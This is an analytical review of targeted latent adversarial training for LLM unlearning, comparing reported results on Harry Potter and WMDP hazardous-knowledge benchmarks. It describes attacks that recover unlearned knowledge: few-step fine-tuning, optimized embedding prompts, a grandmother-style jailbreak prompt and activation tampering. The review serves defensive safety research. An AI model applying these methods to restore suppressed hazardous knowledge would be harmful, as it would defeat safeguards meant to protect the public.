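# Targeted latent adversarial training and the durability of unlearning in language models

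## How targeted latent adversarial training is added to unlearning

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove specific knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Targeted latent adversarial training (targeted LAT) adds a second optimization procedure, called the adversary. While the model trains to forget a text, the adversary disturbs the model's internal state in whatever way best brings the text back, and the model must keep forgetting despite the disturbance. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2025) used this method to unlearn the Harry Potter books and hazardous knowledge of biology and cyberattacks. They posted the paper in July 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025. They claim that knowledge unlearned this way is harder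 to recover through either prompting or retraining.

### Unlearning and relearning

A language model consists of weights, usually billions of numbers that turn a text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of one). Training sets the weights, and fine-tuning adjusts them in a shorter round of training that starts from an already trained model. The weights stay the same whatever the model reads, but its hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes on the way to the output, change with the text. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer reads from a running vector for each token and adds its own result back in. This vector is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of it. Targeted LAT applies its disturbance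 to this stream.

Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the text the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which contains text on which it should behave as before. The surest way to remove the forget set's influence is to train a new model without it, but this is far too expensive for a large model. Developers instead fine-tune the existing model to lower the probability it assigns to text in the forget set while keeping its predictions on the retain set steady.

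Relearning, which means fine-tuning the unlearned model again, often on very little data, brings the knowledge back. How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A company that offers fine-tuning only through its own servers can repair the damage afterwards. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes adding the unlearning update back in after the fine-tuning run. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because the weights have been published for download and can't be recalled, and any user can retrain them in private. So unlearning protects an open-weight model only if it survives fine-tuning by people who want the knowledge.

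Unlearning mostly does not survive further fine-tuning. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) reversed state-of-the-art unlearning of hazardous biology within 16 steps of fine-tuning, on 128 examples or fewer. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that NPO, a common unlearning method, failed within ten steps on Harry Potter text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation with recovery rates above 88%, and adds that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

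Sixteen steps is little training, so the attacker in these tests is probably not teaching the model the material a second time. Cases where the knowledge returns by accident are stronger evidence. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* tested fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of ordinary Wikipedia articles. After 200 steps, models unlearned with earlier methods were back at their original scores on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. General encyclopedia text teaches little about dangerous virology, so most of the knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

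Sheshadri and colleagues start from the argument that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities without removing them. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, describe the same idea with an image from earlier work, in which fine-tuning merely modifies a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. If that is right, an unlearning method that measures progress by the model's ordinary output will stop too early, when the output looks clean but the knowledge is still there.

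### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training looks for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model on them. This search is difficult with language models because the number of possible prompts is enormous and text consists of separate tokens, so an optimizer cannot adjust a prompt gradually toward one that causes failure. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead searches for changes to the network's internal activations, which are continuous and can be adjusted gradually.

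The model is split in two at a chosen layer. The first part, *f*, takes the text *x* to the activations at that layer, and the second part, *g*, takes those activations to the output. The model normally computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), but under attack it computes *g*(*f*(*x*) + δ), where δ is a vector that the adversary adds to the activations.

Training then runs as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the weights stay frozen. The adversary computes how its objective changes with δ, takes a small step that improves the objective, and repeats. Whenever the L2 norm of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a fixed limit ε, the procedure shrinks δ back to that limit. This method is called projected gradient descent. The outer loop then holds δ fixed, computes the model's own loss with δ applied, and updates the weights to reduce that loss. Each new batch of text gets a fresh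 δ. The limit ε is essential because, without it, the adversary could overwrite the activations completely and produce any output, regardless of what information the model had stored.

Casper and colleagues used an untargeted adversary in their paper of March 2024. It has no particular failure in mind and only tries to make the model's loss on the correct answer *y* as large as possible:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

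Here θ stands for the weights and 𝓛 for the loss. The idea predates the paper, which thanks Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Adam Jermyn for posts on it between 2019 and 2022. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect against failures that developers cannot foresee, such as new kinds of attack or behaviours planted in the training data. They used the internal attack only for training, and said explicitly that they were not defending against an attacker with access to the activations. Latent adversarial training usually beat ordinary adversarial training, by a wide margin on images and a much narrower one on text classification, but it did worse in one of the language experiments.

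An untargeted adversary is of limited use for unlearning, because it has no information about what the model is supposed to forget. A targeted adversary does. It takes a specified unwanted output *ỹ* and looks for the disturbance that makes the model most likely to produce it:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

The outer loop trains the model to withhold *ỹ* anyway. Casper and colleagues had left targeted LAT for future work and named unlearning as a likely use. Sheshadri and colleagues, including Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell from the earlier paper, then built it. They also report gains against jailbreaks and hidden backdoors, but they directly compare targeted with untargeted LAT only on jailbreaks, so it is hard to say how much the targeting contributes to unlearning.

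### The losses for unlearning

For unlearning, the unwanted output is the forget set itself. Write a forget text as tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on. The adversary minimizes the usual next-token loss, the cross-entropy, on that text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_j \log P\big(t_j \mid g(f(t_{<j})+\delta)\big)$$

This is the objective that taught the model the text in the first place, except that the optimizer may now change only δ and not the weights. The model then minimizes a different loss on the same text, under the same δ:

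$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = -\sum_j \log\Big(1-P\big(t_j \mid g(f(t_{<j})+\delta)\big)\Big)$$

A retain loss, the ordinary cross-entropy on text *s* from the retain set, runs alongside without the disturbance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = -\sum_j \log P\big(s_j \mid g(f(s_{<j}))\big)$$

The total loss is the sum of the forget and retain losses. Sheshadri and colleagues use this scheme in both WHP-C-LAT, their Harry Potter method, which also trains the model towards a genericized version of the books, and GA-LAT, one of their two methods for WMDP. They also mix in batches of ordinary instruction-following data, again undisturbed. Their appendix is not quite consistent about whether the retain text is disturbed. The retain loss formula has no δ, but according to a sentence just above it, the disturbance applies to every loss except the one on instruction data.

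An adversary might help because of the form of the forget loss. If a token has probability *p*, its forget loss is −log(1 − *p*), which falls towards zero as *p* does. This is safer than maximizing the ordinary loss, which would reward the model without limit for lowering *p* and can ruin the model. But the training signal fades once the model stops producing the token, even if the knowledge remains.

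In an invented example, a model that has undergone some unlearning gives the next word of a forgotten passage a probability of 0.05. The forget loss is −log(0.95), or about 0.05, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. The adversary then finds a small perturbation δ that raises the word's probability to 0.60, and the forget loss rises to −log(0.40), or about 0.92. The gradient of this loss with respect to the word's logit, the raw score the model assigns to it, equals the probability *p*. The downward push on the logit therefore grows from 0.05 to 0.60 and becomes twelve times as strong. The adversary has exposed knowledge that ordinary training would have treated as gone.

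A successful δ may carry part of the answer, because the optimizer builds a separate δ for each text with that text in view. Che and colleagues avoid this in their own attacks by requiring one disturbance to work for any prompt, so they can attribute a success to knowledge already in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not require this, though they speculate that universal attacks might better target the main mechanisms behind an unwanted output. To the extent that their adversary forces answers instead of drawing on the model's knowledge, the model is learning to resist disturbances that have little to do with Harry Potter or virology.

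The method is also difficult to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the disturbance all affected the results, and that training was stable only with the extra instruction data and special handling of numerical errors. Nobody has a principled way to choose ε, the limit on the disturbance's size. If it is too small, the adversary can't find a useful attack, and if it is too large, unlearning can fail. The team encountered the latter problem when they added the adversary to RMU, an unlearning method that steers activations on forget-set text towards a fixed random vector. When they attacked an earlier layer than usual, they had to reduce ε, or the model failed to unlearn at all.

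A single length limit is crude because activations vary far more along some directions than others. When unlearning Harry Potter, Sheshadri and colleagues tried rescaling the activation space to account for this, which weakened the forgetting but did less damage to general ability. All their experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### From activations to weights

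The adversary in this training changes only the model's activations, so any benefit against relearning, where an attacker fine-tunes the weights, would have to carry over from one kind of change to the other. In *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, a talk he gave just before the paper came out, Stephen Casper grouped small changes to activations with small changes to weights as attacks that manipulate the model.

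*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) gives a simple argument for expecting some of a model's tolerance of activation disturbances to carry over to fine-tuning. If a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, and fine-tuning adds Δ to *W*, the output becomes *Wx* + Δ*x*. The layers above therefore receive the old activation plus a disturbance Δ*x*. A model that has learned to tolerate every disturbance up to a certain size should then tolerate any fine-tuning whose effect stays within that size.

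*Vaccine* applies the argument to refusals of harmful requests, adding bounded disturbances at every layer during safety training. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models on 1,000 examples and measured the share of unsafe answers. When 5% of the examples were harmful, 42.8% of their model's answers were unsafe, compared with 52.6% after ordinary safety training. When 20% were harmful, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%. Robustness to the disturbances therefore carried over to fine-tuning in this setting, but the benefit shrank as the share of harmful data grew. The experiment does not directly test unlearning, because refusing a request differs from lacking the knowledge to answer it.

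The same algebra shows where the argument can fail. In targeted LAT, δ is applied only at the chosen layers and its size never exceeds ε. Fine-tuning can change weights throughout the network, including those in *g*, the part trained to ignore the perturbation, and Δ*x* can keep growing as long as fine-tuning continues. A model could be stable for perturbations up to ε and still fail under slightly larger ones. The attacker can also update the weights repeatedly, following the gradient towards the forgotten text. LAT never simulates that process, so its loss does not reward a model for being slow to relearn.

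Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned hazardous biology, and looked for patterns in which attacks succeeded on which models. Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation, which suggests that the attacks exploit related weaknesses. But the largest component separated the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from all the other attacks, including those that disturb the model's activations. Models that were more vulnerable to activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. On this evidence, training against disturbed activations should help more against prompt attacks than against fine-tuning.

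A stronger possibility is that LAT removes the internal machinery that stores and produces the unwanted text. The distinction between activations and weights would then not matter, because an attacker would have nothing to recover through either and would have to teach the model the material again. Sheshadri and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and say their results support but do not yet confirm it. They measured model outputs and left the study of mechanisms to later work. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines the internals of models after LAT, but only for refusal. Scores alone cannot easily distinguish deeper suppression from partial removal, because either could lower a model's score after an attack. Complete removal would be easier to recognize, because fine-tuning on a few examples should then bring back little beyond what those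 examples teach.

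## Harry Potter knowledge tested with prompts

Sheshadri and colleagues first tried targeted LAT on WHP, an existing method for making a model forget the Harry Potter books. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) developed WHP at Microsoft and, in *Who's Harry Potter?*, applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open-weight chat model from Meta. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 GPU-hours for the model's original training.

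### How WHP works

WHP trains the model to replace each word of the books with the word that a model with no knowledge of them would have predicted. Eldan and Russinovich found that the more obvious method, penalizing the model whenever it predicts the next word of the text, worked poorly because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If a character says "my name is Harry", penalizing the last word mainly damages the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is".

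No such model was available, so they estimated its predictions. They first trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it mention Harry Potter even more readily. If a token's logit rises in this "reinforced" copy, the token is probably specific to the books, and WHP pushes it down:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

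Each *v* is a list of logits, one for every possible next token. ReLU keeps the positive differences and sets the rest to zero, and α, set to 5, controls the strength of the adjustment. The formula has little effect where the original model is already almost certain. For example, more training on the books hardly changes the prediction after "Harry Potter's two best friends are".

To handle those cases, they asked GPT-4 to list expressions peculiar to the books and suggest ordinary substitutes. The resulting dictionary of about 1,500 entries turns Hogwarts into "Mystic Academy" and Quidditch into "Skyball". They ran the original model on the translated text and used its predictions in place of *v*<sub>baseline</sub> in the formula. The highest-scoring token became the training label. They then fine-tuned the model on the untranslated text with these labels, so that in a passage about Hermione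 and Ron it learned to predict "Jack" where the book has "Harry".

To measure forgetting, Eldan and Russinovich compiled 300 prompts about the Harry Potter world and had GPT-4 grade the model's completions from 0 to 3. A completion gets a 3 if it reveals a name or detail that is unique to the books and absent from the prompt. It gets a 2 for typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt did not hint at, a 1 for what may be a lucky guess, and a 0 for no sign of familiarity. With *n*₃ and *n*₂ as the numbers of completions graded 3 and 2, and *N* as the total, the familiarity score is

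$$F = \frac{n_3 + 0.2\,n_2}{N}$$

The original model scored 0.290. The score fell to 0.040 after only 20 steps of unlearning and to 0.007 after 80, while results on general benchmarks barely changed. The model still leaked knowledge in a few cases, such as listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. The two researchers warned that their prompts could miss knowledge that a more determined attacker would find, and they released the model so that others could look for it.

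### Earlier attacks on WHP

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found that the WHP model answered Harry Potter trivia about as well as the original model. They argued that the familiarity score overstates WHP's success, because a model must write Harry Potter terms to score high and WHP trains it to avoid them. Their two-choice questions only required the model to answer A or B, not to write those terms.

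An attack through the model's inputs had a similar result. A language model converts each token into a vector, called an embedding, before processing it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, left the weights unchanged and added vectors to the question, optimized to make the model begin its reply as if it were going to answer. On 55 Harry Potter questions, the original model was right 34.5% of the time and the WHP model 3.6%. Under the best attack, the WHP model reached 30.9%. This figure is somewhat generous, because a question counted as answered if the right answer appeared in any of many attempts. Even without optimized vectors, drawing 100 random answers to each question brought the WHP model to 27.8%, so much of the knowledge was evidently still accessible in answers other than the model's most likely one.

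In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether further fine-tuning could bring back unlearned knowledge. They trained a Llama-2-7B model on Harry Potter material, used WHP's labels to make it unlearn that material, and then fine-tuned it on passages with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. After light unlearning, the model produced the missing name in more than 70% of tests. Longer unlearning made the name harder to recover. Since the new training text never contained the name, the model must have kept it through the unlearning.

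### Adding the adversary

Sheshadri and colleagues compared three kinds of unlearning on the same Llama-2-7B-chat model. The first was WHP. The second, WHP-C (C for "contrastive"), trains the model towards the generic text and away from the original text of the books. The third, WHP-C-LAT, does the same while an adversary perturbs the hidden activations to make the original text as likely as possible. All three ran for 100 batches of 16 texts, with four training steps on each batch.

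The team then measured familiarity in five ways:

- **Basic:** the ordinary familiarity prompts.
- **Spanish:** the same prompts in a GPT-4 translation, because unlearning in one language may not carry over to another.
- **Jailbreak:** a prompt worded to coax out knowledge that the model would otherwise withhold. The user claims to be forgetting books that a grandmother once read aloud.
- **Summary:** a general summary of the series, placed in the model's context.
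- **Book text:** the first ten lines of the first book, also placed in context.

They also checked for damage to general knowledge with MMLU, a four-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, where a higher score means less damage. A lower familiarity score means more forgetting.

| Test | Original | WHP | WHP-C | WHP-C-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.533 | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
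| Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Summary | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Book text | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.456 | 0.439 |

The model trained with LAT has the lowest familiarity score on every probe. Its score is about two thirds lower than WHP-C's in Spanish and with a summary in context, and about half as high with the jailbreak prompt. These gaps are several times the reported standard errors. LAT shows no clear gain with book text in context, where the difference is 0.004 and the standard error for WHP-C alone is 0.016.

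The gains are small in absolute terms because the baselines had already removed most of the familiarity this score measures. When prompted in Spanish, WHP-C retained under 6% of the original model's familiarity, and LAT reduced that to below 2%. If every point came from a completion graded 3, LAT would have prevented fewer than three revealing completions per hundred in Spanish and about eight per hundred on the summary probe.

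Differences of this size depend heavily on the grader. Eldan and Russinovich thought GPT-4 was inaccurate enough at this task that they checked their final model's completions by hand. The scale also differs between papers. The original Llama-2 chat model scored 0.290 in Eldan and Russinovich, about 0.39 as implied by the figures in Lynch and colleagues, and 0.533 in Sheshadri and colleagues. Comparisons within one table are safer because the same grader scored every model, but a familiarity of 0.012 is still weak evidence of how much the model knows.

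Several of the probes were also weak. On the WHP-C model, the Spanish prompts and the book text extracted no more than the basic prompts. The jailbreak raised WHP-C's score only from 0.042 to 0.066, and it lowered the original model's score. Only the summary extracted much more, and LAT's absolute gain was largest with that prompt. But the summary mentions Hogwarts and Voldemort, so a model could earn points by copying names from its context, unless the grader discounted them.

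### The choice of baseline

The team built WHP-C, a modified version of WHP, as a base for LAT, and it isn't clearly better than the original. It does worse than WHP on the summary probe (0.116 against 0.071), performs about the same on the other four probes, and has slightly lower MMLU. Adding LAT to WHP-C lowers the summary probe score to 0.039. This is an improvement of 0.032 over WHP, less than half the 0.077 improvement over WHP-C.

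WHP-C-LAT still beats plain WHP on all five probes, but it adds both an adversary and a contrastive loss against the original text. Sheshadri and colleagues did not report results for WHP with only the adversary added, so the table can't show whether LAT needs the contrastive loss or would work better without it.

Adding LAT to WHP-C also lowered its MMLU score from 0.456 to 0.439. The original model scored 0.217 above the 0.25 expected from random guessing. WHP-C lost about 5% of that margin and WHP-C-LAT about 13%. Sheshadri and colleagues accurately describe their method as dominating the other two on everything except MMLU, but the exception matters because more aggressive unlearning of any kind might lower both familiarity and MMLU. A fairer comparison would train WHP-C harder, until its MMLU also fell to 0.439, and then check whether WHP-C-LAT still had the lower familiarity.

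MMLU may also miss some of the damage. Lynch and colleagues found that the original WHP model had lost knowledge of related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Such losses would hardly change the score on a general exam, and the LAT experiment did not test for them.

### A rescaled adversary

A second version of the experiment, in an appendix, comes closer to equal MMLU scores. It uses the rescaled, or "whitened", activation space. The team took the scale of each direction from Harry Potter passages and their generic counterparts, to try to produce disturbances that correspond to coherent features of the text. They also trained the models through low-rank adapters, small added matrices that restrict how the weights can change.

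Adding LAT to WHP-C lowered Harry Potter familiarity only slightly, from 0.130 to 0.119 with the summary, from 0.043 to 0.035 in Spanish and from 0.052 to 0.050 with the jailbreak. Plain WHP had lower familiarity scores than the LAT model on two of the five probes, with 0.085 against 0.119 on the summary and 0.062 against 0.083 on book text.

Adding the adversary no longer lowered MMLU, which was 0.432 for WHP-C and 0.440 with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues present this as a better trade-off, but it looks better because the two baselines scored lower than in the main experiment. Plain WHP dropped from 0.463 to 0.437 and WHP-C from 0.456 to 0.432, while the LAT model barely changed, from 0.439 to 0.440.

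With MMLU roughly equal across the three methods, LAT helped only slightly. This fits the suspicion that part of the gain in the main experiment came from heavier unlearning in general, but doesn't confirm it, because the rescaling may have produced a less useful adversary and the team changed the adapters at the same time.

### Attacks the experiment left out

Sheshadri and colleagues tested only whether prompts could extract Harry Potter knowledge from their models. They never fine-tuned the models to bring the knowledge back, so the experiment provides no evidence about relearning.

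Five of the team had already helped to design a relearning test when they co-wrote *Eight Methods*. In that paper, Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the WHP model on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the series, and its familiarity came close to the original model's. Hu and colleagues later pointed out that the three books directly answer some of the evaluation prompts, such as who Harry's friends are, so part of the recovery could be new learning. Their own test with the missing name avoids this problem. Either test would have shown whether the adversary made the Harry Potter knowledge harder to relearn.

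The team also left out the trivia questions, although the same five authors had argued that familiarity made WHP's unlearning look more thorough than it was. The omission matters more for WHP-C-LAT than for plain WHP, because WHP-C-LAT's training directly penalizes the books' own wording. A model can stop producing that wording and still pick the right answer to a question about the plot.

The experiment was a mild test even of prompting, because all five probes used fixed prompts that were not optimized against the model under test. Schwinn and colleagues had done that kind of optimization with embeddings. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) describes a later evaluation that generates adversarial prompts automatically and counts how often they produce at least one correct reference to the books. It covers WHP and three other unlearning methods, but not WHP-C-LAT.

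## WMDP knowledge tested with fine-tuning in 2024 and again in 2025

Sheshadri and colleagues did run a relearning test in their other unlearning experiment, which used the biology and cyber parts of WMDP. This test is the basis for their claim that targeted LAT makes knowledge harder to relearn. They used Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight chat model built on Mistral-7B, and added the adversary to two unlearning methods, GA and RMU.

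### GA, RMU and the adversary

Gradient ascent (GA) works on the model's output. It uses the same losses as GA-LAT but no adversary, with WikiText as the retain set.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the activations at one chosen layer. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published it in 2024 together with WMDP. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text always produces roughly the same random vector at that layer. The layers above then receive almost no information about the text and have little to build an answer from. On retain text, the activations have to stay close to those of the original model. With the adversary's disturbance δ included, the loss is

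$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x_{\text{forget}}} \big\|M(t)+\delta-c\,u\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t \in x_{\text{retain}}} \big\|M(t)-M_0(t)\big\|_2^2$$

Here *M*(*t*) is the activation for token *t* at the chosen layer, *M*₀(*t*) is the same activation in the original model, *L* is the number of tokens, and *u* is a random vector of length 1, fixed throughout training. Without δ, the formula is plain RMU. The team kept Li and colleagues' settings for Zephyr-7B, with *c* = 6.5 and α = 1,200.

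The formula adds δ to the RMU layer's output, but according to the paper's main text, the team added δ to the activations just before that layer, which worked best of the placements they tried. The layer must then turn these perturbed activations into the same random vector.

The adversary in RMU-LAT is still optimized to make the forget text more likely, but its loss is no longer the opposite of the model's. It could still help for much the same reason as in GA. Plain RMU has little left to correct once the model's activations on ordinary hazardous text match the random vector, but the adversary finds nearby activations from which the model can still produce that text.

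### The 2024 relearning test

To test relearning, Sheshadri and colleagues drew two examples at random from the forget set and trained the unlearned model on that pair for up to 20 steps. They measured its WMDP score after 5, 10 and 20 steps and kept the highest. Each score comes from 1,000 questions. The figures below are means over three training runs with different random seeds, and the WMDP scores include standard errors. AGIEval is a benchmark of general ability, like MMLU.

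| Test | Original | GA | GA-LAT | RMU | RMU-LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, unlearned | 0.625 | 0.374 ± 0.048 | 0.269 ± 0.030 | 0.319 ± 0.027 | 0.250 ± 0.008 |
| Biology, relearned | – | 0.630 ± 0.015 | 0.554 ± 0.038 | 0.503 ± 0.058 | 0.430 ± 0.074 |
| Cyber, unlearned | 0.432 | 0.301 ± 0.003 | 0.296 ± 0.036 | 0.284 ± 0.008 | 0.244 ± 0.008 |
| Cyber, relearned | – | 0.422 ± 0.009 | 0.400 ± 0.011 | 0.350 ± 0.012 | 0.310 ± 0.020 |
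| MMLU | 0.599 | 0.480 | 0.566 | 0.592 | 0.580 |
| AGIEval | 0.395 | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.358 | 0.337 |

After relearning, each LAT model scored lower than its counterpart without LAT. Adding LAT to RMU reduced general performance only slightly, by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval. However, no method resisted relearning well. RMU-LAT had lowered the biology score to 0.250, the level expected from random guessing, but relearning on two examples raised it to 0.430.

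GA-LAT looks especially good because GA is a weak baseline. GA lost about a third of the original model's MMLU margin over guessing, and its biology score after relearning was slightly above the original model's. Adding LAT recovered 8.6 points of MMLU and still left less biology knowledge after relearning. The team describes the improvement as a large margin under all evaluations, but the two models' cyber scores before relearning were nearly the same, at 0.301 and 0.296.

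Switching from GA to RMU also helped more than adding LAT to GA. Plain RMU ended below GA-LAT on both subjects and kept a higher MMLU score.

### Points regained and gap closed

Relearning raised the WMDP scores by an average of 15.7 percentage points. To compare the methods, Sheshadri and colleagues calculated how much of the lost score came back:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{relearned}-\text{unlearned}}{\text{original}-\text{unlearned}}$$

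On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap for models without LAT and 59.9% for models with it. The paper concludes that LAT makes models more resistant to relearning.

RMU on cyber shows how this measure behaves. Without LAT, relearning took the score from 0.284 to 0.350. With LAT, it went from 0.244 to 0.310. Both models regained 6.6 points. The original model scored 0.432, so the gap was 14.8 points for RMU and 18.8 for RMU-LAT, and the same gain closed 45% of one and 35% of the other. The other comparisons follow much the same pattern:

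| Method and subject | Points regained, no LAT | Points regained, LAT | Gap closed, no LAT | Gap closed, LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, biology | 25.6 | 28.5 | 102% | 80% |
| GA, cyber | 12.1 | 10.4 | 92% | 76% |
| RMU, biology | 18.4 | 18.0 | 60% | 48% |
| RMU, cyber | 6.6 | 6.6 | 45% | 35% |

Averaged over the four rows, relearning restored 15.7 points in models without LAT and 15.9 in models with it. LAT therefore did not reduce the number of points regained, and the LAT models finished with lower scores because they had started with lower ones.

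A lower starting point is still a benefit, since the attacker ends up with a less knowledgeable model. Whether LAT also slowed relearning depends on how fine-tuning restores knowledge. If it restores a fixed share of the missing knowledge, a model that has lost more should regain more points, so equal gains would mean that LAT slowed recovery. If it adds a roughly fixed number of points, LAT didn't slow recovery. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. Sheshadri and colleagues also write that LAT can reduce the sample efficiency of relearning, meaning how much the attacker gains from each example, but they used two examples throughout and never measured how many each model would need to reach a given score.

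The differences after relearning are also small relative to the noise. For GA on biology, LAT lowered the final score by 0.076, about 1.9 times the standard error of the difference (√(0.015² + 0.038²) = 0.041). The difference was 1.5 standard errors for GA on cyber, 0.8 for RMU on biology and 1.7 for RMU on cyber. With three runs per method, even a difference of two standard errors would be weak evidence.

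All four differences favour LAT, which would be unlikely if LAT had no effect and the comparisons were independent. They probably are not independent, because the paper gives one MMLU score per method, which suggests that the same models unlearned both subjects. With RMU, the evidence for LAT is clearer before relearning, when its advantage is 2.5 standard errors on biology and 3.5 on cyber. The results are therefore better evidence that LAT deepened the initial unlearning than that it made the unlearning more durable.

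### Whether fine-tuning teaches the answers

A relearning test is informative only if the knowledge comes from the model and not from the new training data. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that many tests fail to separate the two. They used Phi-1.5, a small model that could not have learned the answers to the TOFU benchmark because it was released before TOFU, whose questions concern 200 invented authors. When they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark, its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, so the training must have revealed patterns that helped it guess. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

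This is a good reason to distrust tests that use hundreds of questions, but it is unlikely to explain the 2024 results. RMU's gain of 18.4 points on biology means about 184 more correct answers out of 1,000, and two examples can't contain that many facts. The examples also came from a collection of documents, so they could not have revealed patterns in how the WMDP questions were written. Phi-1.5, by contrast, was trained on the same kind of question it was later tested on.

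Feng and colleagues also cite a result from Łucki and colleagues, who fine-tuned an RMU model on five examples from the retain set. The model's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning. Retain-set text isn't supposed to contain the hazardous material, so most of the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights, as in the WikiText tests. The result also suggests that the 2024 attack was mild, because that attack closed only 60% of the gap for plain RMU on biology, while this one closed 94%.

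A restored WMDP score doesn't necessarily mean that the model can explain what it knows. Feng and colleagues scored relearned models by the probability of the answer's letter and by the probability of its text. Fine-tuning tended to restore the original accuracy when they scored letters but not when they scored text, particularly for models unlearned with NPO. The relearning scores therefore show that unlearning left usable knowledge behind, but they don't measure how much the model could help someone in practice.

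### The 2025 retest

Che and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods, including RMU with LAT, which they write as RMU+LAT. Three of them, Stephen Casper, Aidan Ewart and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also co-wrote the 2024 paper. The team is therefore less likely to have misunderstood the method, but the retest is not fully independent.

They unlearned hazardous biology, but not cyber, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each method trained on 1,600 forget-set examples and up to 1,600 from WikiText. They saved eight checkpoints per method, at even intervals during training, and reported the one with the best "unlearning score". The score subtracts the loss of general ability from the loss of WMDP knowledge, then divides by the original model's WMDP margin over guessing:

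$$S = \frac{(W_0-W)-(U_0-U)}{W_0-0.25}$$

*W* is the WMDP biology score, *U* is a measure of general ability, and the subscript 0 marks the original model. MMLU and AGIEval each make up a quarter of *U*. MT-Bench makes up the other half, and because it grades long answers, it also detects incoherent writing. A score of 1 means that the model scores at chance on WMDP with no loss of general ability.

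Of the eleven attacks, five work through the prompt and six tamper with the model by disturbing its activations or by pruning or fine-tuning its weights. The table shows WMDP biology scores before any attack and after the most successful attack of each kind. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | MT-Bench | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
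| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

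GradDiff, which is closely related to GA, widens the difference between the model's losses on the forget and retain sets. RepNoise, RR and PB&J alter the activations that hazardous text produces, as RMU does. ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

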